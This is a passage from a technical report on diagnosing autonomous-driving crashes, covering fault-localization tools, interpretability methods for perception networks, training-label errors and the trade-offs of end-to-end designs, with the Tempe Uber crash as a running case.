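ROCAS, a tool by Feng and colleagues, re-simulates the crash. It first makes the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, such as moving a car or removing a building. It then compares the messages between modules in the two runs and finds the module whose output diverged first. Finally, it restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

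The car must also behave almost as before until it reaches the accident scene. Otherwise, a setting that kept it parked would count as a repair. Using immediate braking as the correct plan has the same problem.

Narrowing the search to one module matters because Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search of all the modules found no answer in 12 hours.

In one group of accidents, Apollo drove into a car moving at 0.98 meters a second because it classified anything slower than 0.99 as stationary. ROCAS found that lowering this limit to 0.50 prevented the collision, which gives engineers a specific rule to reconsider.

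Feng and colleagues define a root cause as a triggering object together with a wrong setting, which excludes a network's weights. LAV, a research driving system they also tested, stopped in a roundabout because a red truck resembled a red traffic light in its camera image. Its network estimated a braking probability of about 0.2, and the software braked for anything above 0.1. ROCAS identified the threshold as the fault. Raising it prevented the stop, but the network would still confuse red trucks with red lights. In a similar case, LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

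Feng and colleagues checked the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and the cars completed more of them than with the old settings. This is a fair test of whether the changes cause trouble in similar scenes, but it is less useful for finding out whether a car with a threshold of 0.9 still stops for a red light that its network detects poorly.

ROCAS identified a setting for ten of the twelve accident types, covering 137 of the 144 accidents. In the two types where it failed, it had identified perception as the module that diverged first. This is thin evidence that ROCAS fails on perception faults, and Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to missing features instead. In one type, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or behind, and the software had no function for avoiding this. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination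 and wandered off the road.

The comparison between the two runs may also have pointed to perception for the wrong reason. ROCAS had prevented one of these accident types by removing a building from the scene. Perception's output should change when a building disappears, so perception could have been the first module to differ between the runs even if it made no error.

### From the module to the code

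Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present HINT, which looks for the faulty module and then for the faulty code inside it. It uses language models to suggest which module failed, check that suggestion against the recorded messages and the traffic scene, and try to separate the original error from its effects on later modules. The language models then compare what the design documents require with what the code does.

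A real Apollo bug shows why the second step is needed. The car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because the prediction module wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. This looked like a planning fault, but the planning module's response was reasonable given that prediction. The prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the error was in one condition that discarded valid paths for nearby vehicles.

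HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine historical Apollo bugs in the test (88.9 percent). Such a small sample is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. Starting from the failure alone, HINT ranked the faulty function among its top ten candidates for seven of the nine bugs and for 81 percent of 63 injected faults.

Zheng and colleagues created each case by changing one function in Apollo, and kept the case only if the unchanged version passed the same scenario. Every case therefore has one known fault, and repairing it prevents the failure. They acknowledge that HINT assumes a single dominant faulty module. In the invented crash with three faults, such a tool could correctly name any one of the three modules, but its answer would leave out the other two. The cases include no perception faults. Zheng and colleagues say that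 adding them would require reproducible perception failures with reliable labels.

HINT does not re-simulate the failure, so it needs less computation than ROCAS or ADSDx, a 2025 method that Zheng and colleagues describe as repeatedly substituting correct outputs. But HINT's diagnosis is inferred, so engineers still need to test it by making the repair.

### From simulated crashes to real fleets

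These results apply only partly to real fleets. The most transferable step is ACAV's comparison of predicted and actual movement, which needs logs but no simulator. Even this step depends on what the car records. When Sun and colleagues adapted ACAV to Autoware, another open-source driving system, ACAV could no longer identify errors in obstacle priority or high-level driving decisions because Autoware's messages had no fields for them.

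The success rates are much less likely to carry over to real crashes. Programs that search for failures produced most of the crashes, so the mix of causes reflects what those programs look for rather than what happens on the road. Sun and colleagues also say that their injected faults do not reflect real ones. Apollo is closer to a commercial product than most research software because Baidu, its developer, operates driverless taxis, but the public version may differ from what those taxis run. ACAV and ROCAS tested Apollo in a simulator whose maker discontinued it in 2022, so their results are harder to repeat.

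The lack of perception faults is probably the largest gap, because the errors at Tempe and in the Cruise dragging began in perception. Wang and colleagues studied perception crashes, but in a simulator that supplied the true position of every object. After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct those positions from the car's own sensors, and an object the sensors barely registered may also be hard for people to locate.

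Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies treat their crash data as proprietary. A company could run a fairer test by taking crashes it has already diagnosed and giving such a tool the logs without the diagnoses. The two Waymo collisions with the same towed pickup would be good test cases, since Waymo attributed both to one prediction error. None of the four research groups had access to cases like these.

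## Can a fault be traced inside a perception network?

Engineers can sometimes trace a fault inside a perception network, but they need the recorded sensor data, the exact network and time to experiment with both. They can then identify which part of an image, or which signal inside the network, changed a label in one scene. Explaining why training produced this behavior takes far more work. Researchers have tried most of these methods on benchmark data, not on crashes.

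### What a stored label leaves out

The classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The standard formula, softmax, gives class i the share e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ), where z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores. The perception system then outputs the class with the largest share.

The table uses invented scores for two scenes. In each, a passing shadow lowers the raw score for "pedestrian" by 0.1.

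| Scene | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Other | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim street | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.200 | Pedestrian |
| Dim street, with shadow | 0.386 | 0.406 | 0.208 | Bicycle |
| Bright street | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Pedestrian |
| Bright street, with shadow | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | Pedestrian |

If the car logs only the winning label, the logs for the two streets look the same until the shadow falls. One class's lead over another in raw score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. That lead is ln(0.41/0.39) ≈ 0.05 on the dim street and ln(0.98/0.01) ≈ 4.6 on the bright street, so overturning the bright-street label would take a change about 90 times as large.

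In Tempe, Uber's software alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second. The network may have scored the two labels almost equally, or it may have been confident in every frame but kept changing its answer. Engineers might handle near-ties by smoothing labels over time or by passing both candidates on to prediction. For confident errors, they would examine the network and its training data. The NTSB's table lists labels without scores, so readers can't tell which problem Uber had.

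### Running the network again

To rerun the network, engineers need the raw sensor data and the exact software and weights, because retraining changes the network. Uber's software should have been easy to keep after the Tempe crash, because the company's other cars of that model used the same system as the crashed car.

The full scores for every object take up only 4 kilobytes a frame, assuming ten classes, 100 objects and 4 bytes a score. Activations, the values a network's units compute for one input, take up much more space. A layer that holds 256 numbers for each cell of a 200-by-200 grid produces about 20 megabytes a frame at 2 bytes a number, or 200 megabytes a second at ten frames a second, and a network has many layers. Engineers will usually have to recompute activations rather than store them, and they can use the stored scores to check whether the rerun matches what happened on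 the road.

Even with the right software, a rerun may not match what happened on the road, partly because the timing can differ. Uber's software gave more recent detections higher priority when it combined data from its sensors, so a camera result that arrives a few milliseconds later in the laboratory could change which sensor's detection takes priority. A busy computer in the car may also have skipped frames that a laboratory computer has time to process. Unless the log identifies the skipped frames, the tracker then receives data it never had on the road.

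Hardware arithmetic can also change the result of a rerun. Computers round every result, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of products in an order that varies between runs, but the resulting differences would rarely overturn even the dim-street lead of 0.05. Reduced precision is a bigger concern. If the car's computer stores raw scores as 8-bit numbers ranging from −10 to 10, neighboring values are 0.08 apart, which is more than that lead. A full-precision rerun could then produce a different label, so engineers should rerun the network several times on the same type of computer as the car's.

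### Changing the input

Once a rerun reproduces the error, engineers can change one feature of the input while keeping the weights fixed. If the label changes, that feature was a cause of the error for that network in that scene. Feng and colleagues did this by removing the red truck that had made LAV stop in a roundabout.

Engineers can also remove a whole sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector combining cameras and lidar that kept 85.2 percent of its mean average precision, a standard detection score, without the cameras and 67.3 percent without the lidar. Its training included randomly missing sensors, and a network without such training might process a blank camera image as an unfamiliar scene. These scores are averages over a whole dataset, so an engineer would still have to repeat the test on the crash recording to learn which sensor mattered there.

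Some networks output a figure for how much they draw on each sensor, but this is a poor substitute for testing the network with the sensor removed. In *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), lidar's share averaged 44 percent for objects with fewer than 5 lidar points and 48.5 percent for objects with more than 100, although the number of points differed at least twentyfold.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that leading systems lost 5 to 16 points on a 3D scene-labeling score when one sensor was faulty or badly calibrated, and that combining a corrupted sensor with a sound one can give worse results than using the sound one alone. If the network gives the right label once the cameras are off, the camera data caused the error. Engineers would still have to check whether the camera was faulty or the network gave a sound image too much weight.

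One weakness of the experiment is that the edited input may be unlike anything in the network's training data. If an engineer covers a bicycle with a gray rectangle and the label changes, the rectangle itself may have caused the change, rather than the loss of the bicycle. Engineers can reduce this risk by trying several kinds of replacement, including a realistic image of the road behind the bicycle.

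### What heat maps can show

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts with the grids of activations in a late layer. It calculates how much a tiny increase in each grid's activations would raise the score for a class. It then multiplies each grid by that amount and adds the grids together, and the map is brightest where the sum is highest.

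A map that highlights a cyclist's legs may not explain why the network chose its label. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews the reasons for caution. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produce nearly the same map after the network's weights have changed. Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted features, retrained the network and found that several methods ranked features hardly better than chance. Other researchers changed images too slightly for a person to notice and got different maps.

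Engineers can run such checks on their own network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a check that replaces the weights in ten randomly chosen layers with random values and measures how much the map changes. Another check shuffles the image's pixels. A map that stays mostly the same after the weights are replaced can't reflect what the network learned, and one that does so after the pixels are shuffled can't reflect what was in the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights.

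A deletion test is more direct. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting altered images, accepts a map only if deleting the highlighted area changes the score more than deleting random areas does, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

Heat maps may be least reliable when a network makes a mistake, such as mislabeling a pedestrian, and those are the cases that interest an investigator most. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested Grad-CAM heat maps on detectors of faked images from 20 generators, and the maps were more accurate where the detector was better at its task (a correlation of 0.94). Where the detector could not tell real from fake, the highlighted regions had no relation to the regions that changed its score. The study compared groups of images, not single mistakes, and its results may not apply to road scenes.

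Grad-CAM measures only the effect of a very small change to an image, and removing a person's legs is a large change. The map is best used to choose what to alter in the next rerun.

### Reading and altering the network's activations

Engineers can study the activations instead of the image. In probing, they train a small program to predict something from the activations, such as whether the detector is missing an object. *TRIM* (2026) applies this idea to a lidar detector without changing the detector. It tracks statistical summaries of the activations over several frames and predicts missed objects better than a comparable monitor that uses one frame. The summaries would also take far less storage than the activations, so a car could plausibly log them.

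The result is a correlation. The activations may change because the scene is crowded or the object is far away, and the detector may miss the object for the same reason. A monitor can use the correlation to give a useful warning, but an investigator can't conclude from it that the activation pattern made the detector fail. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a study of language models, gives the general reason, which is that two networks can match in everything an observer records and still respond differently when somebody alters an activation.

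Activation patching is an experiment of that kind. Engineers run the network on two inputs, save an activation from one run and insert it into the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on an image network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies, replacing the output of one internal module at a time with the output from another run and tracking the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain". Engineers could do the same for the hypothetical cyclist whom a detector misses at dusk, saving the activations from an image in which the cyclist's legs are brightened and inserting them into the dusk run layer by layer. If patching the sixth layer restores the cyclist's score, that layer carries information that was missing from the dusk run.

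Each patch requires a separate run of the network, which takes little compute for twelve layers but a lot for millions of single units. To reduce the number of runs, engineers can estimate the effects from gradients and test only the patches with the largest estimates.

Single units are also hard to interpret because one unit typically responds to several unrelated things, according to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026). Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on the original network's activations, represent those activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to bicycle wheels. To find out whether the original network uses a feature, engineers can force it to a large value during a run, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) calls steering. Steering could show that the wheel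 feature can change a label, but not that it did so in a crash. To test that, engineers would have to start from the feature's recorded value, switch the feature off and see whether the label becomes correct.

A fault may not trace to any single feature or layer. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) disabled randomly chosen weights in networks that detect objects in everyday photographs, using 100 random selections for each test. In DETR, the oldest of the three designs tested, disabling half the weights that relate different parts of the image to one another lowered the score for locating objects by 39 percentage points and the score for labeling them by 29. Disabling 30 percent of these weights in only one of the network's successive blocks changed the labeling score by 0.44 to 1.1 points, whichever block they chose. They concluded that several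 blocks hold the information needed to tell classes apart.

Such redundancy makes a network robust but also makes its errors harder to trace. An engineer who tests the blocks one at a time may find no fault in any of them, as can happen with modules when preventing a crash requires repairing two together.

### Searching the training data

Soon after the Tempe crash, IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported that most experts seemed to suspect the system had mislabeled the pedestrian. They thought a person pushing a bicycle with bags produces an unfamiliar pattern of lidar points. The NTSB later confirmed the mislabeling but not the reason for it. Uber could have begun to test the experts' guess by counting the people with bicycles in its labeled training data.

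A count depends on the labels, which may be incomplete. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four public datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The original labels missed 41.5 percent of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1 percent in Cityscapes, both well-known sets of driving images. The KITTI figure is less alarming than it looks, because it includes areas that the dataset's makers deliberately marked "don't care", and most of the missing objects were small or partly hidden. Objects labelled with the wrong class were much rarer than missing objects.

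If a person in a training image has no label, the training procedure normally treats a correct detection of that person as an error and adjusts the network's weights to prevent it. The results on KITTI fit this. YOLOv8-L, a detector tuned to the original labels, scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that recognizes objects from their written names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the tuned detectors had become biased toward the original data.

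Software can help find label errors, but not reliably. The simplest method worked best. It looks for objects that a detector reports but the labels lack, starting with the detections that have the highest confidence scores. On KITTI, it found 62 percent of the label errors, and 57 percent of its flags were real errors. Three specialized methods did worse on every dataset.

Influence functions estimate how much a single training example affected a particular result. If L is the network's error and H is a matrix describing how the total training error curves as the weights change, then counting example t slightly more in training changes the error on scene x in proportion to −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t). Here ∇L(t) is the direction in which changing the weights increases the error on t fastest. With this formula, engineers don't have to retrain the network without each example. But H has a row and a column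 for every weight, so it has 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million weights, and in practice engineers approximate it.

The influence-function approximation seems to get worse as the task gets harder. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90 percent of the mislabeled images in a set of handwritten digits, with under 1 percent false alarms. On chest X-rays, the scores separated wrong labels from right ones less clearly. Road scenes are probably more like the X-rays than the digits. Influence functions can also rank only the examples in the training set, so they won't reveal that the set has no images of people pushing bicycles.

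Engineers can look for patterns in a detector's misses to find what is absent from its training data. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors on people with hidden body joints. The gap in miss rates between people with hidden and visible joints averaged 21.1 percentage points for the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed more people who stood with their legs together. These correlations may not be causal, since parked cars that hide people's legs may also make a street more cluttered, but engineers can use them to decide which examples to count first.

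### Retraining and comparing

Retraining gives causal evidence about the training data if engineers compare enough networks. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same data can disagree about a difficult scene.

Suppose engineers retrain the dusk detector ten times, adding 5,000 examples of cyclists at dusk in five runs and 5,000 in daylight in the other five. If all five "dusk" networks detect the cyclist from the crash and none of the "daylight" ones do, the shortage of dusk examples was very probably a cause. If the type of example made no difference, all five successes would fall in the dusk group by chance only once in 252 times. If four of the daylight networks also succeed, the original network may have missed the cyclist because of chance variation in training.

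Few published studies run this test on a real failure. Researchers more often introduce a fault deliberately and then look for it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), for instance, gave 10 percent of the training examples a wrong label, retrained the network and checked whether influence scores identified the mislabeled examples. Random label errors are easier to find than the consistent omissions in KITTI.

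### Running other detectors on the Tempe scene

Engineers can also run different detectors on the same scene. Kohli and Chadha (2018), in *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, ran four on the dashboard video that Uber released after the Tempe crash. The video has 24 frames a second, and the impact comes at frame 95. Elaine Herzberg's feet appear at frame 60 and her whole outline by frame 73. Two neural networks, YOLO and RetinaNet, detected a person at frame 74, about 0.9 seconds before impact. An older method that uses hand-designed edge patterns detected her one frame later but raised many false alarms. A third network, SSD, did not detect her until frame 90, about 0.2 seconds before impact. Brightening the video and raising its contrast never produced an earlier detection, and often made YOLO lose her for a time.

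These results can't show that Uber's software should have recognized her in time. The software had already registered an emergency by frame 74. Starting 5.2 seconds before impact, its labels had come from lidar, which doesn't need street lighting. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour as the crash also found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

In the study, YOLO marked a pedestrian and a bicycle as two objects in frame 87, while Uber's log for the same moment has one object labeled "bicycle". So at least one detector available in 2018 could separate the two, even in bad video.

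Running several detectors on one scene can help distinguish a hard scene from a weak detector. *WorkIng* (2026) applies this reasoning to highway work zones. If every detector fails, the data are probably too poor. If only one fails, that detector has a weakness, which could be in its design or its training examples. Applying this test to the Tempe crash would require running several lidar detectors on Uber's recording. The closest test is Uber's rerun with its later software.

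### When modules share features

The perception network described so far has a clear boundary, with sensor data going in and labeled objects coming out. Many newer systems lack this boundary. One large network, called a backbone, turns the sensor data into learned features, and several smaller networks, called heads, use those features to detect objects, track them and predict their paths. In *Li-ViP3D++*, detection and path prediction share a set of internal vectors, one for each possible object.

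An investigator can easily misread the log of a system with a shared backbone. Suppose the log shows a cyclist in the correct position and a predicted path that goes straight, although she was turning. In a modular system, the prediction module would be at fault because it received a correct input and produced a wrong output. With a shared backbone, the prediction head received the backbone's features instead of the logged position. Those features may have represented her location well but her turning badly, so the fault may lie in the backbone, which detection also uses.

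Replacing one module's output with a correct one, such as a perfect detection, doesn't locate the fault either, because the predicted path stays the same if the prediction head doesn't use the detection. Engineers could instead freeze the backbone and train a new prediction head on its features. If the new head predicts the turn, the features contained the necessary information and the old head failed to use it. If several new heads fail, the backbone probably lost the information.

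A system can be called modular and still share features between tasks. Feng and colleagues describe LAV as a representative modular design, with perception, prediction and planning in sequence. But in the code they print, one call to one network returns both the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles. If both were wrong, an investigator could not tell from the log whether a bad prediction had led to the bad plan.

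A shared backbone also complicates repairs. When engineers retrain it to predict turning cyclists better, they change the features that detection uses and may make the system worse at detecting something else.

### Repair without explanation

An engineer might reply that developers can prevent the next crash without tracing the fault inside the network. They can collect many scenes like the one that went wrong, improve the software until it handles them, and check that it still handles everything else. Uber described a process of this kind at its self-driving unit, which searched its recorded driving for particular road scenarios and used them for labeling and simulation tests. People also rely on many things, including some medicines, that have well-measured effects but poorly understood mechanisms.

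This argument is strong and has statistical support. If new software handles n independent scenes without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 scenes, that limit is about one failure in 1,000. Heat maps and patched activations provide no comparable guarantee.

A repair can also leave the network unchanged. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) adds rules that overrule the detector. For example, if the vehicles ahead don't stop for what looks like a stop sign, the software can infer that the detector misidentified the sign. The rule is easy to understand and to check in a log. But it depends on other drivers behaving properly, and in Austin in January 2026 several drivers passed a school bus with its red lights flashing.

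The engineer's argument is weak because it doesn't specify what "like" means. A developer who believes that the detector fails at dusk will collect dusk scenes. But if the real cause is low contrast between a rider's legs and the road, the detector will also fail at noon when a rider in dark trousers crosses fresh asphalt, and the 3,000 dusk scenes won't cover that case. A developer who knows the mechanism can tell which scenes to collect.

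The test scenes may also share the faults of the training data. If the same labeling rules produced both, people the labelers skipped are unlabeled in both, and software that ignores them can still pass. A developer who had tested YOLOv8-L only against KITTI's original labels would have seen a score of 74.7 and had no reason to expect 26.7.

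## What record is left when one network drives end to end?

When a single network turns sensor data into a driving path, investigators can read its input and output, but they have no outputs from separate modules to compare. They can still rerun the network and experiment on it. Naming the component that failed doesn't help them, because the system has only one. Some developers keep readable outputs inside the network or add a separate program that checks its plans, and these additions largely determine how much an investigator can learn after a crash.

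### Three designs and their logs

The simplest design is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path with no readable steps in between. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early networks of this kind as hard to interpret and hard to train, because their developers had not also trained them on tasks such as detecting objects. The car can log its sensor data, each planned path, the commands to the steering and brakes, and its own motion. At ten paths a second, each with 30 positions of two 4-byte numbers, the planned paths take up only 2.4 kilobytes a second, so a car could easily keep them all. An investigator who plots them can see when the plan changed and by how much, but not what caused the change.

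A staged network keeps the steps of a modular system but trains them together. One example is UniAD, a research system from 2023. According to Guan and colleagues, its stages detect objects, track them, map the road, predict paths, estimate which areas other road users will occupy, and plan the car's own path. Queries connect the stages, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024). A query is a list of learned numbers that can stand for one possible object. *GraphAD* (2024) cites transparency and interpretability as reasons researchers brought such stages back into end-to-end networks.

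An investigator could log UniAD's objects, tracks, forecasts and plan, and the record would look much like Uber's interface log. But as with a shared backbone, it would be a weaker guide to the cause of a crash, because the stages exchange queries rather than the readable entries in the log. Joint training also changes what counts as an error. It tuned UniAD's detection and prediction to support planning, so the network may have learned to tolerate position errors that don't affect the plan.

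Even the order of the stages in a log can mislead. PARA-Drive, a later system, runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel, which made it nearly three times as fast, according to *ProDrive* (2026). A log of such a system could list a forecast just before a plan, even though the planner never used that forecast.

In the remaining design, a learned driver proposes a path and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. The log can hold each proposal, the checker's decision, the limit that a rejected path broke, and the path the car followed. If engineers wrote the checker as ordinary rules, investigators can read it line by line. They can also trace a crash to specific components again, because a crash on an accepted path involves two errors: the driver proposed a bad path and the checker failed to reject it. Engineers can also count the rejected proposals to see how often the network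 suggests something dangerous, before anyone gets hurt.

### The Tempe crash with other software

Suppose the SUV in Tempe had the same sensors but ran one of these designs instead of Uber's software, and still hit Elaine Herzberg. The software behavior in the next few paragraphs is hypothetical, apart from the comparisons with Uber's system.

If a single network had been driving Uber's SUV, investigators would have about 56 planned paths, ten for each of the 5.6 seconds that the pedestrian was in the sensor data. Suppose the paths all run straight up the lane, with the planned speed falling slightly in the last few seconds. The real SUV also slowed slightly, and the NTSB could explain why because Uber's log included a plan to slow down for a right turn. The paths alone wouldn't show whether the network was slowing for the turn or responding weakly to the pedestrian. To find out, engineers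 would have to erase her from the recording, rerun the network and compare the planned speeds. If the speeds were the same without her, she didn't cause the slowdown.

A network that drives end to end need not sort road users into classes, so investigators would have no changing labels to explain. They would also have no equivalent of the NTSB's finding that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

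A staged network could produce a log that closely resembles Uber's, with a label that alternates between "vehicle" and "other" and a forecast that runs up the left lane. Relabeling erased the pedestrian's history in Uber's system, but it probably would not in a staged network, because the query for her track can carry her earlier movement through a change of label. An investigator would then need to find out why a query that included her sideways movement led to a forecast with none. Or suppose that 2.5 seconds before impact, the forecast had her crossing the road but the planned path still went straight on. That would have been a planning fault in Uber's system, but the planner in a staged network may have worked from the queries without using the forecast.

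If a checker had reviewed the network's planned path, the log would record that the network proposed driving straight on and the checker accepted. A simple rule that predicted where Herzberg was heading from her earlier movement could have rejected the path in time, and investigators could read the checker's code to find out why the checker accepted it. Perhaps it ignored any object that had not kept the same label for a second, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber faced the same trade-off between false alarms and late braking, and adding a checker moves it to another part of the software.

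Most of the Uber rules that mattered in Tempe have no written counterpart in a single network:

| Uber's hand-written rule | Single network | Staged network | Learned driver with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop an object's earlier positions when its label changes | None | None, if queries carry the track | Only if the checker keeps its own tracks |
| Choose a goal from the label, with none for "other" or for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | None, if the forecasts are learned | Possible, if the checker predicts paths by rule |
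| Wait one second before emergency braking | Only if engineers add it after the network | Only if engineers add it after the network | Likely in some form, to filter out false alarms |
| Limit braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³ | Only if engineers add it after the network | Only if engineers add it after the network | Likely, as a limit on the paths it accepts |

A network without Uber's one-second wait rule might still behave as if it had one. People seldom brake hard for something they can't identify, so a network that learned from their driving might also hesitate. That hesitation would be spread across its weights, so an investigator would have no line of code to find and no engineer to ask about it. Investigators could still read some settings, such as how much sensor history the network receives. If it received only the last second, it could not have used more than about 1.8 meters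 of Herzberg's walk at any moment.

### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo say

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that Tesla used to prefer a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla switched to an end-to-end design because "codifying human values was really difficult". His concession about debugging, which matters to crash investigators as well as engineers, deserves some trust because it counts against the design he was presenting. Uber's rules illustrate the difficulty of codifying values, since somebody had to decide how many avoided false alarms would justify a one-second delay in a real emergency and write the answer down as a number.

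Wayve, a British developer, trains one foundation model, a large general-purpose network, for the whole driving task. The company mainly argues that the network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. This argument concerns performance and does not address what record engineers could read after a failure.

Waymo combines parts of all three designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model whose parts exchange learned features and whose training signal runs through the whole system. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to check plans on the road, run simulations and grade the driving. It doesn't list crash investigation as a use, but investigators could use the same outputs.

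Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) dismisses large numbers of small specialized models as "modular spaghetti" that engineers can't maintain at scale. It also warns that a pure end-to-end network risks "black box failures" because it is hard to understand how the network makes decisions. Waymo's answer is a separate layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

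Waymo calls that layer "AI-based", so it is only partly a rule-based checker. An investigator could probably learn which limit it applied to a path, but if a network judged whether the path complied, the investigator would face the same questions about a wrong verdict as about any other network error. According to the 2025 description, the part of the model that plans the car's path also produces signals for validating it, so one error could affect both the path and the check on it. Waymo doesn't explain how heavily the layer relies on those signals. The layer's logged verdicts would be valuable evidence in the cases where cars drove past stopped school buses, because if it was checking those paths against traffic law, it must have accepted them.

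Waymo's training methods also lengthen the search for a fault's origin. The car runs a compact "student" network that learned to imitate a larger "teacher". Waymo trains the driver partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties, and uses a third system, the Critic, to flag poor driving. The driver, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. A bad habit could therefore come from the imitation, the teacher, the simulated traffic or the Critic's judgments. Engineers could start by running the teacher on the crash recording. If the teacher drove well, the fault arose when the student learned to imitate it, but if the teacher made the same mistake, they would have to search the teacher's training.

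Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, but he gives no test results there. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with Waymo's long head start. It names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers that have gone further toward end-to-end driving.

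### The case for end-to-end driving

When a module passes on only the highest-scoring label, the next module gets no information about a close second. An end-to-end network can pass on features that reflect both candidates, so a tiny change in the scores need not change the plan much. In Tempe, that might have prevented the loss of Herzberg's tracking history. Engineers can also solve the problem in a modular system by passing on all the scores or, as Uber did after the crash, by keeping the history.

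Joint training has a benefit that is harder to copy. When engineers train each module separately, errors can build up from one to the next. For example, a planner trained only on perfect object positions may respond badly to a detector that tends to place distant cyclists too far to the right. If the two train together, the planner can learn to allow for the detector's bias. According to *ProDrive*, UniAD showed that joint training significantly reduces these compounding errors.

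Some evidence also suggests that a network with fewer readable stages can drive better. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) introduces UAD, which does without UniAD's compute-heavy stages and hand-labeled 3D objects. In an open-loop test, which compares plans with a recorded drive that they can't affect, 0.43 percent of UAD's planned paths led to a collision over a three-second horizon, compared with 0.71 percent for UniAD. UAD also ran 3.4 times as fast. In a simulated town, it beat VAD, another staged system, by 41 points on a driving score. These results come from research systems and can't show which design is safer on real roads, but they suggest that developers may have to give up some performance to keep a fuller record.

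If so, a car that crashes less often could be better even if its crashes are harder to investigate. Passengers and pedestrians benefit from an explanation mainly when it helps someone prevent another crash. Supporters of end-to-end driving can also point out that engineers can repair a network by adding training data.

### Repair through data

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of repair. The researchers tested it on UniAD and other networks using nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They count a failure when the planned path would hit a road user or barrier at its recorded position. They then give GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, the views from six cameras with the network's output drawn on them. GPT-4o classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, describes it in a sentence or two, and uses the description to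 write a request for training scenes. A video generator produces scenes of that kind, and the researchers retrain the driving network on the old and new data together.

The three categories come from experts' explanations of 27 failures. GPT-4o extracted keywords from the explanations, a clustering program sorted 32 keywords into three groups, and GPT-4o named the groups. GPT-4o's choice of category matched the experts' about 92 percent of the time, but Ma and colleagues seem to have measured this on the same 27 failures that produced the categories.

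A category such as "weather" can help engineers decide what kind of scene to collect. Unlike a component-level finding, it doesn't show whether the network missed an object, predicted its path wrongly or planned badly around it. It also doesn't explain how the error arose inside the network, because GPT-4o receives pictures and outputs but not the network's activations. GPT-4o would probably have labelled the Tempe crash "foreground", since a woman with a bicycle was in the road, but that label would fit almost any collision with a pedestrian.

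The descriptions can be wrong even when experts agree with them. In one rainy scene, the experts, GPT-4o and a simpler version of the method all blamed a slippery road. That can't have caused the failure, because no car drove the planned path and no tires slipped. The path overlapped another vehicle's recorded position, as it would have on a dry road. The experts also mentioned reduced visibility, which is a possible cause. Engineers could test it by using the video generator to make the scene dry. If the network then planned a safe path, the rain had mattered.

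The categories and descriptions still seem to contain useful information. Retraining UniAD on randomly duplicated scenes gave an average collision rate of 0.35 percent, and generated scenes that did not target its failures gave 0.31 percent, the same as the original network. With targeted scenes, the rate fell to 0.19 percent. These are small numbers of crashes, however, and a later count of individual failures shows how uneven the repair was:

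| Round of retraining | Failures at the start | Fixed | New | Failures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
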